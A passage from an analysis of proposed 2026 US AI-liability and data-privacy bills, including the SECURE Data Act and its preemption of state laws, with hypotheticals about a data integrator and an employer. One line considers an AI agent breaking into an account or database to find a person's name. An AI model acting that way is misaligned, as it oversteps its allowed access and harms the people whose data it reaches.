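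In the web-only case, the assistant's provider would be liable as the developer if the applicant proved a defect or carelessness. In the open-weight case, the employer that ran the model could be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Foreign developers would also have to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits.

If the developer is American and solvent, however, the employer might escape liability even after removing the model's safeguards. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Since customers are known to remove safeguards from open-weight models, the employer could argue that the developer should have expected it to do the same.

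The foreign data seller mostly falls outside the bill. A plaintiff could argue that the seller's record-matching software is an AI system and that the integrator, as deployer, is liable for it, but a plain list of addresses would not qualify as an AI system.

The rule on shared fault also needs redrafting. It would make developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm that each caused. Joint and several liability normally means that each party owes the whole loss, so courts would have to decide whether each owes all of it or only its own share.

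#### The other liability drafts

Blackburn's draft puts a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and deployers, which is closer to shared liability. PYMNTS reports that it would also phase out Section 230. That would change little for the example integrator's attributions, which probably have no immunity anyway, but the integrator could no longer claim immunity for false records it passed on unchanged.

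The Hawley–Murphy bill would matter to the example service only if its agent broke into an account or database to find a name. Even that limited proposal faces opposition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

#### The SECURE Data Act

This bill would give people rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale. Data brokers would have to post a public notice and register with the FTC within a year of enactment, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The bill exempts nonprofits and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and it does not count disclosures for news-gathering as sales. These exceptions cover several of the lawful uses that liability might otherwise discourage.

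The bill probably wouldn't apply to the example integrator. It covers a company that depends on selling data only if the company handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, and the integrator names about 7,430 people. A large data seller would be covered, but the bill's definition of "personal data" excludes publicly available information, so an address from a county register might not count.

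The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill. They would have to give a company written notice and wait 45 days before suing, and a company that fixed the problem and promised not to repeat it would have committed no violation. That may be reasonable for a broken opt-out form, but it makes little sense when a stalker already has someone's address, because the company can't take the address back.

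The bill would also bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to" its provisions. It expressly preserves the FCRA and the federal driving records statute, but California's Delete Act and Connecticut's right to delete profiles would probably become unenforceable. A small integrator could then be exempt from the federal law because of its size and no longer subject to those state laws. The integrator might also argue that the ban covers state privacy torts, because the wording is broad.

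Supporters of the SECURE Data Act want one national standard to replace the privacy laws of 22 states, while critics say the bill would weaken stronger state protections and favour large technology companies, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). StateScoop's *SECURE Data Act* reports that the House subcommittee split along party lines. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026).

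#### Overriding state AI laws

Other drafts would limit how states can regulate AI. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years. Senate negotiators have combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The effect on the nurse would depend on whether a court treated a state privacy statute as an AI law when a company used a model to break it.

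Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, are preparing new bills on AI testing, consumer safeguards and company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).
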